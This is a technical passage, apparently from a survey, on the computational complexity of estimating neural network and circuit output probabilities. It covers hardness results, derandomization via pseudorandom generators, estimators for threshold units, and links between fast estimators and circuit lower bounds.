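Karp and Luby's result is consistent with the NP-hardness of relative error for CNF formulas, even though every CNF formula is the negation of a DNF formula. The four-clause formula above, for example, is false exactly when a and b are both 0, or b and c, or c and d, or d and a, which is a condition in DNF. The estimator can therefore approximate the probability that a CNF formula is false. Subtracting this estimate from 1 gives the probability that the formula is true with the same additive error, but that error can be large relative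 to a small probability. If the probability of being false is estimated as 1, give or take 1 percent, the probability of being true could be 0, 10⁻⁹, or nearly 0.01.

### Theorems about networks themselves

The networks above can have as many neurons as the formula has clauses. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines how narrow a ReLU network can be while such problems remain hard. Its networks have only three neurons per layer and take a single real number as input. That number encodes each variable as one base-4 digit, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The layers read the digits in turn, while a second stored value records which clauses have failed. The table shows the result for the formula "(y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂)".

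| y₁, y₂ | Input | Failed clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5/16 | none | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 7/16 | "not y₁ or y₂" | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 13/16 | "y₁ or not y₂" | 3/16 |
| 0, 0 | 15/16 | none | 0 |

The output is 0 exactly when the input encodes a satisfying assignment, so counting how many of the 2ⁿ encoded inputs give 0 is #P-complete. Deciding whether more than half of them give 0 is PP-complete. Both results concern averages, because both problems depend on the fraction of inputs that give 0.

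The proof of the majority result needs a repair, but the theorem still holds. The proof starts from formulas with three variables or negated variables per clause, and Akmal and Williams showed in 2021 that the majority question for those formulas can be solved in polynomial time. Because the network construction handles clauses of any length, the proof can instead start from unrestricted CNF formulas, for which the question is PP-complete.

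Both results also apply only to the encoded inputs, and a random number between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being one. Whether counting and majority questions stay hard for such narrow networks over the whole interval is an open question. Bournez and colleagues did extend a different result to the whole interval, showing that at width 4, deciding whether any input gives output 0 is NP-complete. That result doesn't address how common such inputs are.

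Most hardness theorems about networks are of this kind because they come from the study of verification, the task of proving that no permitted input leads to a bad output. Such problems belong to coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short certificate, in this case a bad input. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that checking whether the output ever exceeds a threshold is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The result holds for any threshold and any set of permitted inputs that contains a small ball.

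Their construction also shows how far apart verification and averaging can be. It starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, and the network adds up weight × |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. For a triangle with weights 2, 2 and −5, the output is

f(x) = 2|x₁ − x₂| + 2|x₂ − x₃| − 5|x₁ − x₃|.

The output can be positive only if the graph's nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have positive total weight. In the triangle, separating node 2 from the others gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the input (0, 1, 0) produces an output of 4. Deciding whether such a split exists in an arbitrary graph is NP-complete.

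The average is easy to calculate. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, every |xᵢ − xⱼ| has mean 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the average output is 2/√π times the sum of the weights. For the triangle, the average output is about −1.13. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a similar formula exists for every network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

Adding one ReLU at the output of a network f makes the average hard to estimate to within a percentage. The average of ReLU(f(x)) is 0 if f is never positive. If f is positive at some input, continuity makes it positive nearby too, so the average is above 0. An estimate with any relative-error guarantee would therefore reveal whether f is positive anywhere, which is a verification problem. Hardness results for verification thus apply to estimating, to within a percentage, how often or by how much a network exceeds a threshold.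 They don't rule out additive estimates.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hardness does not always depend on finely tuned weights, because exact verification can stay hard after a little random noise is added to them. An adversary first chooses a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and then Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, is added to every weight. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every such network.

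The proof uses formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or so contradictory that every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Telling these apart is NP-hard. In the corresponding networks, the largest possible output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for a contradictory one. The noise is too weak to close this gap, because the gap and the noise's total effect both grow in proportion to m. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03 percent for 64 clauses. The argument needs a large gap. When Soltanalian made the whole difference depend on a single part of the network, the noise allowed by the proof's bound fell from about 0.001 to 0.00001 as the network grew 128-fold.

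This theorem, too, is only about whether a bad input exists. Each hidden neuron in the construction depends on at most three inputs, so the network's average over the permitted inputs is easy to compute with or without noise. Soltanalian also notes that the theorem applies to adversarially chosen networks and gives no prediction for trained ones.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting these regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is more than one region, and under standard assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number even to within an exponential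 factor. This is a problem for an estimator that computes the average region by region, but an estimator may not need the regions. With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the average has a simple formula however many regions there are.

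## Can sampling be replaced by a deterministic method at no great cost?

Sampling achieves a small additive error on every network, but it needs random bits. A deterministic estimator could avoid them by using a short, fixed list of test inputs that gives nearly the right average for all networks up to a given size. Such lists have been proved to exist. Whether a deterministic algorithm can compute one in polynomial time is an open problem, though most theorists expect that it can.

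### The Circuit Acceptance Probability Problem

The Circuit Acceptance Probability Problem (CAPP) is to estimate a Boolean circuit's acceptance probability from its description, to within a fixed additive error, say 1/10. Sampling does this with 99 percent confidence in 265 runs, whatever the size of the circuit. A deterministic algorithm must stay within the same error on every circuit, with no chance of failure.

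Every problem in BPP reduces to CAPP. Suppose a randomized algorithm answers a yes-or-no question x correctly with probability at least 2/3. Once x is fixed, the answer depends only on the coin flips, and a circuit not much larger than the algorithm's running time can compute it from them. The circuit accepts at least 2/3 of all coin-flip sequences if the right answer is "yes" and at most 1/3 if it is "no". An estimate of this fraction with error at most 1/10 is above 0.56 in the first case and below 0.44 in the second, so it determines the answer. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for CAPP would therefore give P = BPP.

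One example is checking whether two long expressions in a single variable define the same polynomial of degree n. The randomized test evaluates both at a random element of a finite field. Two different polynomials agree at no more than n points, so with 10n elements to choose from, the test errs at most 10 percent of the time. It takes time of order n, up to logarithmic factors. The obvious deterministic test evaluates them at n + 1 points, which takes time of order n².

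A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for CAPP would be a slightly stronger result than P = BPP. A BPP algorithm never accepts on about half of its coin-flip sequences, but a circuit may accept about half of its inputs, and solving CAPP requires a good estimate even then. The generators described below would solve CAPP, so they would give the stronger result.

### Turning a hard function into test inputs

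A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that circuits up to a given size cannot distinguish from random. If the seed is short enough, one can try every seed instead of choosing one at random.

Nisan and Wigderson showed in 1994 how to build a pseudorandom generator from a hard function f, meaning that no small circuit can predict f's value on a random input noticeably more than half the time. Small circuits therefore can't reliably distinguish that value from a coin flip. Evaluating f on many separate random inputs would use more random bits than it produced, so their generator evaluates f on overlapping parts of one random seed.

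For example, suppose a seed of 10,201 bits is arranged in a grid with 101 columns and 101 rows. Each polynomial ax² + bx + c, with arithmetic modulo 101, selects one bit from each column x, in the row given by the polynomial's value at x. The function f turns these 101 bits into one output bit. There are 101³ such polynomials, so the seed produces 1,030,301 output bits. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two values of x, so any two selections share at most two bits of the seed.

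The proof relies on the small overlap. Suppose some circuit accepts the generator's output with a probability 0.1 higher than it accepts random strings. If we replace the m output bits with truly random bits one at a time, the acceptance probability falls by 0.1 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.1/m or more. A slightly larger circuit can then predict that output bit from the earlier ones with probability at least 1/2 + 0.1/m. We next fix all the seed bits outside the predicted bit's selection to the values that help the prediction most. Each earlier output bit depends on at most two of the seed bits that remain free, so a table with four entries can supply it. The predictor and the tables together form a circuit that guesses f better than chance. If f is hard enough, no circuit of that size can do this, so the original circuit cannot exist.

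A seed of 10,201 bits has far too many possible values to try. Trying them all is feasible only if the seed is at most a constant times log m bits long. The parts of a seed that short have to overlap more, and an overlap of k bits requires a table with 2ᵏ entries. The proof still works with the larger tables if f is hard even for correspondingly larger circuits. Because the inputs to f are only about log m bits long, an algorithm that takes exponential time on them still takes polynomial time in m.

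Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if some problem in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) on n-bit inputs, requires circuits of size 2^(αn) for some constant α > 0 and all large n. This hypothesis guarantees only that every smaller circuit fails on at least one input, but the pseudorandom generator in the proof needs a function on which smaller circuits do little better than guessing.

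Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan bridge this gap with an error-correcting code. They encode the table of all the function's values and treat the encoded table as a new function. A circuit that guesses the new function slightly better than chance gives a badly corrupted copy of the encoded table. A small decoding circuit could use that copy to compute the original function on every input, which the hypothesis rules out.

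*Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) gives a version of the resulting guarantee. Its hypothesis is that some problem solvable in linear memory requires circuits of exponential size. In that case, for circuits C with n inputs and size up to a fixed power of n, there is a generator G with a seed of order log n bits such that

|Pr[C(r) = 1] − Pr[C(G(s)) = 1]| < 1/n,

where r is a random n-bit string and s is a random seed.

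### Running the network on every output

The deterministic estimator runs the network on the generator's output for every seed and averages the results. If the network takes Gaussian inputs, a circuit first converts the generator's bits into approximately Gaussian numbers.

A seed of c · log₂N bits has Nᶜ possible values, so running a circuit with N gates once for each seed takes about N^(c+1) steps. For a circuit with a million gates, the deterministic method needs a million runs if c = 1 and a trillion if c = 2, while sampling needs 265 for an error of 1/10. The deterministic method is slower, but only by a polynomial factor.

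*Nearly Optimal Pseudorandomness from Hardness* (Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the seed length of the best conceivable generator for circuits of size N and error ε as roughly log N + 2 log(1/ε) bits. A seed of that length produces about N/ε² strings, which is N times the number that sampling needs, however small ε is.

The method also gives no insight into the network. The list of strings depends only on the network's size, so one could write it down before training the network. The weights matter only for running the forward passes, as in ordinary sampling. The method also fails on rare events. An average over a million strings is a multiple of one in a million, so it cannot represent a catastrophe probability of 10⁻¹². A proof that P = BPP would show that estimating averages does not require randomness, but it would not make any estimate take less computation than sampling.

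### How much slower than sampling?

The classical proofs of P = BPP from circuit lower bounds give very slow algorithms. Doron and colleagues report that when these proofs are applied to a randomized algorithm with running time t, the resulting deterministic algorithm takes time at least t⁸. When t is a million, that is at least 10⁴⁸ steps.

They trace much of the loss to the way these proofs extend one pseudorandom bit to many. Using overlapping parts of a seed doubles the seed's length, which squares the number of strings. Replacing the output bits one at a time requires an error below ε/t in each bit, which adds another 2 log t bits to the seed.

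Doron and colleagues avoid both losses by producing a whole block of bits at once. They encode the hard function's table with a code whose symbols are long blocks of bits, and the seed picks one symbol. The block only has to look as if it contains a lot of randomness, because a second short seed can then concentrate that randomness into nearly uniform bits. The deterministic algorithm runs in time t^(2+α) for any small constant α > 0, or roughly 10¹² steps when t is a million.

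This result requires a stronger hypothesis. Some function computable in time 2ⁿ must require circuits of size 2^((1−α′)n), with α′ close to 0, even if the circuits may receive a certificate for the answer and use coin flips to check it. That size is close to the largest that any function requires. *Simple and fast derandomization from very hard functions* (Chen and Tell, 2020) gives a simpler proof of the same result. It also shows that if the hypothesis covers only circuits that check certificates without coin flips, the time rises to about t⁴, or t³ if the function's whole truth table can be computed quickly.

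Goldreich points out in his comments on *Nearly Optimal Derandomization under Assumptions* that trying every seed of a standard generator cannot take much less than t² steps, because a circuit can contain the list of test inputs. Suppose the list has 30,000 strings. A circuit with about 600,000 gates can check whether the first 20 bits of its input match those of any string on the list. It accepts all 30,000 strings but at most 3 percent of random inputs, so the estimator returns 1 when the true average is below 0.03. A list that works for all circuits with a million gates must therefore be longer than 30,000 strings.

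Chen and Tell got below t² by noticing that this argument gives the circuit too much freedom. The circuit comes from running a randomized algorithm for T steps on an input of n bits, so those n bits are the only part of it that an adversary can choose. If n is much smaller than T, the input has no room for a list of T strings, and a list of about n strings can suffice. The deterministic algorithm then takes time n · T^(1+ε), for any small constant ε > 0. They prove this under two hypotheses:

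- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no circuit of polynomial size can invert.
- Some problem solvable in time 2^(kn), for a large constant k, cannot be solved in time 2^((k−δ)n), even by an algorithm that gets 2^((1−δ)n) bits of extra information for each input length. Here δ is a small constant.

Any proof that uses such a generator requires at least a slightly weaker form of the second hypothesis. With somewhat stronger hypotheses, the time falls to n^(1+ε) · T for many running times, including polynomial ones.

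Here, the n bits describe the network. A fully connected network uses each weight once per forward pass, so n and T are of similar size, and n · T is no better than T². At 32 bits per weight, the contest network with 327,680 weights takes about ten million bits to describe. A list of about that length requires about ten million forward passes, compared with 265 for sampling. The result helps more when a network reuses its weights many times in one pass, as a transformer does at every position in a text.

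Much shorter lists suffice for a circuit that almost always gives the same output. Chen and Tell show that if a circuit of size N with N input bits gives one output on all but 2^(N^(1−γ)) of its 2ᴺ inputs, a list of N^γ strings is enough to find that output. Here γ can be any small positive constant. Such a list identifies the usual output but does not help measure how often the exceptions occur.

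### Is a factor of n necessary?

Chen and Tell also argued that no worst-case method could avoid the factor of n. The simplest case of the argument, which goes back to Williams, starts with a k-CNF formula, a CNF formula with at most k variables or negated variables per clause. Splitting its v variables into two halves gives n = 2^(v/2) assignments to each half. A satisfying assignment is a pair of these, one from each half, that together satisfy every clause. Counting the satisfying pairs directly takes about n² steps.

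Suppose someone supplies a polynomial of degree about n and claims that its value at j is the number of first-half assignments that fit the j-th second-half assignment. If the claim is true, the polynomial's n values add up to the total count. A randomized algorithm can check the claim in about n steps by comparing the polynomial with the true one at one random point. If a deterministic algorithm could check it in n^(2−ε) steps, a machine that guesses the polynomial and then checks it could count the satisfying assignments in well under n² = 2ᵛ steps. Under #NSETH, a counting version of the nondeterministic strong exponential-time hypothesis, no such machine works for every k.

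In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved results that make #NSETH false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of any k-CNF formula with v variables and m clauses in time

(v + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(v · log log v / √log v)),

for each fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than v. The algorithm is deterministic, and a machine that is allowed to guess can always choose not to, so the algorithm contradicts #NSETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic counting algorithm for three variables per clause.

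The argument that a factor of n is necessary therefore rests on a false hypothesis. So does the claim by Doron and colleagues that their t² bound is nearly optimal, which relied on a related hypothesis about proving formulas unsatisfiable. No one has shown that either bound can be beaten. As Fortnow notes, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, and the pair-counting problem in the middle of the proof might be hard for some other reason.

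The new algorithm also has no practical use for counting. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Provably, without unproven assumptions, a deterministic algorithm must read on the order of n positions to estimate the fraction of ones in an n-bit string, while a randomized algorithm needs to read only a constant number. A deterministic method may therefore need about n extra steps, which is far less than multiplying the whole running time by n.

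### Free lunch derandomization

A deterministic method can be faster still if it may fail on inputs that are infeasible to find. *Towards Free Lunch Derandomization from Necessary Assumptions (and OWFs)* (Ball, Chen and Tell, 2025) studies this as "free lunch" derandomization. If the randomized algorithm takes time T, the deterministic one takes almost the same time, T^(1+O(ε)). Any randomized polynomial-time search for an input on which it gives a wrong answer succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the input length.

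An estimator's inputs are networks. Training is an efficient procedure that outputs a network, so the guarantee would cover trained networks, provided an efficient process could also have produced the training data. It would even cover networks trained to mislead the estimator.

The saving is possible because the list of test inputs can be much shorter, as Chen and Tell's earlier work explains. A list that works for all 2ⁿ inputs of length n needs on the order of n strings, but about log n random strings are enough to give the right answer with high probability for the outputs of n fixed sampling procedures.

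Free lunch constructions also choose the strings differently. *Hardness vs Randomness, Revised* (Tell, 2022) describes algorithms that extract pseudorandom strings from the input they have to decide about. Given a network x, such an algorithm computes a hard function f(x) and uses the result to generate test inputs for x. If the network behaved differently on these inputs than on random ones, one could use the difference to compute f(x) faster than the hardness hypothesis allows. The estimator reads the network's weights only to choose test inputs, without analyzing how the network works.

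Chen and Tell gave the first free lunch result in 2021. It assumed one-way functions and a function with many output bits that is *non-batch-computable*, meaning that computing all the bits together takes about as long as computing each one separately. Many functions lack this property. For example, the usual formula takes n multiplications for each entry in the product of two n × n matrices, or n³ in total, but fast matrix multiplication finds all n² entries with far fewer. The result also assumed that no fast algorithm can print even an approximate version of the function's output.

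Ball and colleagues replaced this with more standard hypotheses. The table lists the options, all of which also assume that one-way functions exist. In every row, the function must be hard on almost all inputs that any polynomial-time procedure can generate.

| What the hard function must be like | Deterministic time |
|---|---|
| Non-batch-computable (2021 result) | T^(1+O(ε)) |
| Computable by shallow circuits of size T^(1+ε), but not by randomized algorithms in time T^(1−ε) | T^(2+O(ε)), or T^(1+O(ε)) with about log n bits of advice |
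| Computable in time T, but not by randomized algorithms that use memory T^(1−ε) and time T^(1+ε) | T^(2+O(ε)), or T^(1+O(ε)) with about log n bits of advice |
| Computable in time T^(1+O(ε)), but its output is hard to learn from a few of its bits | T^(1+O(ε)) |

The advice is a short string that depends only on the input length. Ball and colleagues can remove it in the second and third rows by replacing the assumption of one-way functions with a broader one about fast generators. Such a generator must run in nearly linear time, fool linear-time algorithms, and be able to produce strings much shorter than those algorithms' inputs.

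Hardness on all efficiently generated inputs is necessary for free lunch derandomization. If the method only has to work on most uniformly random inputs, it is enough that one-way functions exist, which most cryptography already assumes. Under that assumption, a deterministic method can replace sampling with almost no overhead for most networks whose weights are uniformly random bits.

### P = BPP in 2026

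*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) lists P = BPP as an open question as of July 2026 and reports that an overwhelming number of computer scientists believe the two classes are equal. They believe this because they find the circuit lower bound for E much more plausible than the claim that randomness adds power.

Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem needs an exponential lower bound for Boolean circuits, which the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP does not supply. The proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix requires algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which is more than any polynomial but much less than exponential. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) also explains that Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones, so the result does not separate the corresponding Boolean classes.

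Researchers removed randomness from algorithms for two long-studied problems in 2026. In June, five researchers gave a fast deterministic parallel algorithm for bipartite matching, which pairs up two groups according to a list of acceptable pairs (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song found a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, using ideas that came almost entirely from an AI model. Only a randomized algorithm had previously reached linear time (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so the new algorithm removes randomness while slowing the computation by at most a constant factor. Neither algorithm solves CAPP. For general circuits, a deterministic CAPP algorithm even modestly faster than trying every input would yield circuit lower bounds. *Better Hardness via Algorithms, and New Forms of Hardness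 versus Randomness* (Chen 2022) develops this connection.

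## For which networks is a fast worst-case estimator known, and why is it hard to prove more?

For some small classes of networks, researchers have found a fast deterministic estimator and proved that it works on every network in the class, without relying on unproven hypotheses about hard functions. Nobody has proved that such an estimator exists for all circuits. Extending the existing proofs to all networks of constant depth would also settle questions about circuits that have been open for decades.

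### A single threshold unit

A threshold unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is at least θ, and 0 otherwise. The inputs that produce a 1 form a halfspace, the part of the input space on one side of a flat boundary. With Gaussian inputs, the weighted sum is itself Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the probability of a 1. Random bits are harder because counting the inputs that produce a 1 exactly is #P-complete.

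The difficulty comes from large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can go through the input bits one at a time and keep a table of how many settings of the bits so far produce each running total. With 300 input bits and weights between 0 and 100, the total never exceeds 30,000, so the exact count takes about nine million table updates. With 32-bit weights, the total could take more than a trillion values.

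The same kind of table works for any program that reads each random bit once and has few possible memory states. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a related result, L = RL = BPL, meaning that a deterministic algorithm with logarithmic memory can replace any randomized algorithm with logarithmic memory. The improvement is in memory, because the table already gave these algorithms' acceptance probabilities in polynomial time.

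In 2010, Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda found a way to handle large weights. They studied the knapsack problem, which asks how many subsets of a set of items have a total weight of at most C. Counting the inputs that activate a threshold unit is the same problem, because replacing xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ wherever the weight is positive turns "the sum is at least θ" into "the total weight is at most C", with no negative weights left.

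For each count a, their table stores the smallest capacity at which at least a subsets of the items considered so far fit, whereas the usual table stores a count for each capacity. It keeps only counts spaced by a factor of 1 + ε/(n + 1), so the rounding errors from all n items add up to a relative error of about ε. For 300 inputs and an error of 1 percent, the table needs about 6.3 million entries per item, or 1.9 billion in all.

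The size of the table doesn't depend on how rare the event is, because the error is relative. Sampling would need about 10¹⁰ runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 1 percent, and about 10¹⁶ runs for a one-in-a-trillion probability. The NP-hardness argument for relative error doesn't apply here, since it is easy to tell whether a single unit ever outputs 1.

### Reading a probability off a bell curve

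Another method for threshold units gives only additive error, but it extends to larger networks. It uses the fact that a sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, is nearly Gaussian.

Suppose a unit reads 102 random bits and outputs 1 when

20a + 10b + x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ ≥ 70.

The weights on a and b dominate, so we try all four settings of those two bits. We treat the sum of the other 100 bits as Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Since the sum is a whole number, we lower each cutoff by half a unit when computing the estimates.

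| a, b | Needed from the other 100 bits | Gaussian estimate | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40 | 0.9821 | 0.9824 |
| 1, 0 | 50 | 0.5398 | 0.5398 |
| 0, 1 | 60 | 0.0287 | 0.0284 |
| 0, 0 | 70 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

The four estimates average 0.3877, which matches the exact answer to four decimal places. Treating the whole sum, including a and b, as a single Gaussian gives 0.357. The last row shows why the method controls only additive error. Its estimate is more than 20 percent too high, which hardly affects the average but would matter if that row were the event of interest.

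For an arbitrary unit, the algorithm sorts the weights by size and removes the largest until none of the rest exceeds τ times the square root of the sum of their squares. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the Gaussian estimate is then off by at most 0.56τ. In the example, τ is 0.1 once a and b are removed, so the error bound is 0.056, far more than the actual error.

Some units never reach that point because their weights keep shrinking quickly, like 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each removal then reduces the remaining sum of squares by at least a fraction τ², so the remaining weights are tiny after about 1/τ² removals, up to a logarithmic factor. The removed weights differ so much in size that their possible sums are spread out, and few are close enough to θ for the remaining bits to change the output. The algorithm can therefore ignore the remaining bits.

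In both cases, the number of weights to enumerate depends on the tolerance τ and not on n, so the running time is polynomial in n for a fixed τ but grows exponentially with 1/τ². With τ = 0.01, the bound allows more than 10,000 dominant weights, and trying 2^10,000 settings is infeasible. The knapsack table avoids this problem. Enumeration is fast when few weights dominate, and weights drawn independently from a bell curve rarely include a dominant one.

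These algorithms read the weights, but a fixed list of test inputs also works. *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (Tell, 2017) reports that the best known pseudorandom generator for halfspaces, by Gopalan, Kane and Meka, has a seed of log(n/ε) bits, up to factors of log log(n/ε). Running the generator on every seed gives a single list, only slightly longer than polynomial in n/ε, that can be used to estimate every halfspace's acceptance probability to within ε.

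### Several units and curved boundaries

A network that outputs the AND of m threshold units in one hidden layer accepts an intersection of m halfspaces. Harsha, Klivans and Meka built a generator for intersections in which no unit has a dominant weight, so the m weighted sums jointly behave like m correlated Gaussians. In 2019, O'Donnell, Servedio and Tan removed the restriction on the weights. For a fixed error, their seed length is log n times a power of log m, so the list of test inputs is longer than polynomial but far shorter than the list of all inputs.

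Guaranteeing relative error is NP-hard for intersections of halfspaces. The clause "x or not y or z" holds exactly when x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1, so every CNF formula is an intersection of halfspaces, one for each clause. Adding a single AND gate on top of the threshold units therefore removes the knapsack algorithm's guarantee for rare events.

A polynomial threshold unit compares a polynomial in its n inputs, rather than a weighted sum, with a threshold. In 2014, De and Servedio gave a deterministic algorithm that estimates the probability that the polynomial exceeds the threshold, for any fixed degree d. For a fixed additive error, it runs in time polynomial in n^d, which is roughly the number of coefficients. A polynomial of Gaussians need not be Gaussian (the square of a Gaussian is not), so the algorithm breaks the polynomial into simpler ones whose values are nearly jointly Gaussian and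 computes the probability from those.

Estimation to within a relative error is NP-hard even at degree 2, because it would distinguish a unit that never outputs 1 from one that sometimes does. Suppose a bit xᵢ assigns each node i of a graph to one of two groups. The number of edges between the groups is then the sum of xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ over all edges (i, j). A unit that tests whether this sum is at least k outputs 1 on some input exactly when the graph can be split with at least k edges between the groups, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

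### Deeper circuits with few wires

A threshold circuit arranges threshold units in layers, and TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Far less is known about estimating the acceptance probabilities of these circuits than those of single units. Servedio and Tan built a pseudorandom generator for depth-2 circuits with n inputs and at most n^(2−ε) wires (connections between units or from inputs to units). Its seed has n^(1−δ) bits, for a small δ that depends on ε, so trying every seed is faster than trying every input but still takes far more than polynomial time.

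Tell gave the first deterministic algorithm for sparse threshold circuits of any constant depth, but it solves an easier problem than CAPP. Goldreich and Wigderson had introduced this problem under the name quantified derandomization. The circuit comes with a promise that it gives the same output on all but B of its 2ⁿ inputs, and the algorithm has to find out which output that is. In the ordinary derandomization problem, B is a third of all inputs. For circuits of depth d, Tell's algorithm allows

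B = 2^(n^(1−1/(5d))) exceptions and n^(1 + 2^(−10d)) wires,

and its running time is only slightly more than polynomial.

Both limits are strict. At depth 2 with a million input bits, the formulas allow about 2^251,000 exceptions among the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 1,000,013 wires. A fully connected layer from a million inputs to a million neurons has a trillion wires, so the theorem does not cover ordinary dense networks, even those that almost always give the same output.

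The promise lets the algorithm work with a small part of the input space. The algorithm fixes most of the input bits by a pseudorandom rule, which makes many threshold gates nearly constant, and it replaces those gates with constants. Enough bits stay free that this part still contains far more than B inputs, so the exceptions can't fill much of it. The simplified circuit's usual output there is therefore also the original circuit's usual output. Tell adapted the technique from a proof by Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan that sparse threshold circuits cannot compute certain functions, even approximately.

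Running the circuit on many related inputs and taking a majority vote turns the ordinary problem into the easier one. If the original circuit accepts two thirds of its inputs, the new circuit accepts nearly all of its own. The vote adds wires. Tell does this with n^(1 + O(1/d)) wires, which is still more than the algorithm can handle. At depth 10, the algorithm can handle an exponent of at most 1 + 2^(−100), while the vote needs 1 plus a constant divided by 10.

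Closing this gap, even with a much slower algorithm, would give a deterministic algorithm for the ordinary problem on all TC⁰ circuits. It would run in time 2^(m^(1−c)) on circuits with m inputs, for some constant c > 0. The gap has stayed open partly because the wire limit nearly matches the best lower bounds. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs n^(1 + c′) wires to compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd), where c′ shrinks exponentially with d. For larger circuits of arbitrary constant depth, there are few proven limits on what they can compute that an estimator could exploit.

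### How an estimator proves a lower bound

NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, in which a "yes" answer may have an exponentially long certificate. Most theorists believe that NEXP contains problems that no polynomial-size circuit can solve, but nobody has proved this, even for TC⁰ circuits. The October list of OpenAI's results includes no such proof.

Williams (2012), in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization*, showed that an estimator only slightly faster than exhaustive search would prove that NEXP contains problems without polynomial-size circuits. In one version of the result, a deterministic algorithm must estimate the acceptance probability of circuits with n inputs to within 1/6, in time 2ⁿ/n¹⁰, for all circuit sizes up to n raised to a power of log n. With 300 inputs, such an algorithm could still take about 10⁶⁵ steps, so even an estimator too slow to use in practice would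 be enough for the proof.

The proof assumes that every problem in NEXP has small circuits and derives a contradiction. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, there is a problem H that a machine can solve in time 2ⁿ by guessing a certificate and checking it, but that no such machine can solve in noticeably less time. Under the assumption, the fast estimator can be used to build a machine of this kind that does solve H in noticeably less time, which contradicts the theorem.

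1. **Write the question as a huge formula.** For an n-bit input x, the question "is x in H?" becomes a list of about 2ⁿ clauses, up to a polynomial factor. A small circuit can print any clause, given its number. A theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs lets one choose the list so that if the answer is "no", every assignment of the variables fails at least half of the checks.
2. **Compress the certificate.** A satisfying assignment is exponentially long. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson proved that if NEXP has small circuits, then every "yes" answer has a certificate that a small circuit W can reproduce. Given the number of a variable, W outputs its value.
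3. **Guess the circuit.** The machine guesses W, which takes polynomially many bits instead of about 2ⁿ.
4. **Build a checking circuit.** A new circuit D takes the number of a check as input, finds the variables involved, looks up their values with copies of W, and outputs 1 if the check passes. If the answer is "yes", the right guess of W makes D accept every input. If the answer is "no", D accepts at most half of its inputs whatever W is.
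5. **Run the estimator on D.** An error of 1/6 is small enough to tell these two cases apart. If D has n + 4 log₂ n inputs, trying them all takes n⁴ · 2ⁿ runs. The estimator is faster by a factor of about n¹⁰, and takes about 2ⁿ/n⁶ steps.

The machine solves H in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The assumption must be false, so NEXP has problems without small circuits.

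The same argument applies to restricted circuits if D belongs to the restricted class. Santhanam and Williams, and Ben-Sasson and Viola, later made the clause-printing part simple enough for constant-depth circuits. A deterministic estimator for TC⁰ would therefore imply that NEXP is not contained in TC⁰. *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (Oliveira, 2018) describes how Williams already used this method to prove that NEXP is not contained in ACC, by finding a faster satisfiability algorithm for ACC circuits. These are constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a fixed number.

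### Which estimators the barrier covers

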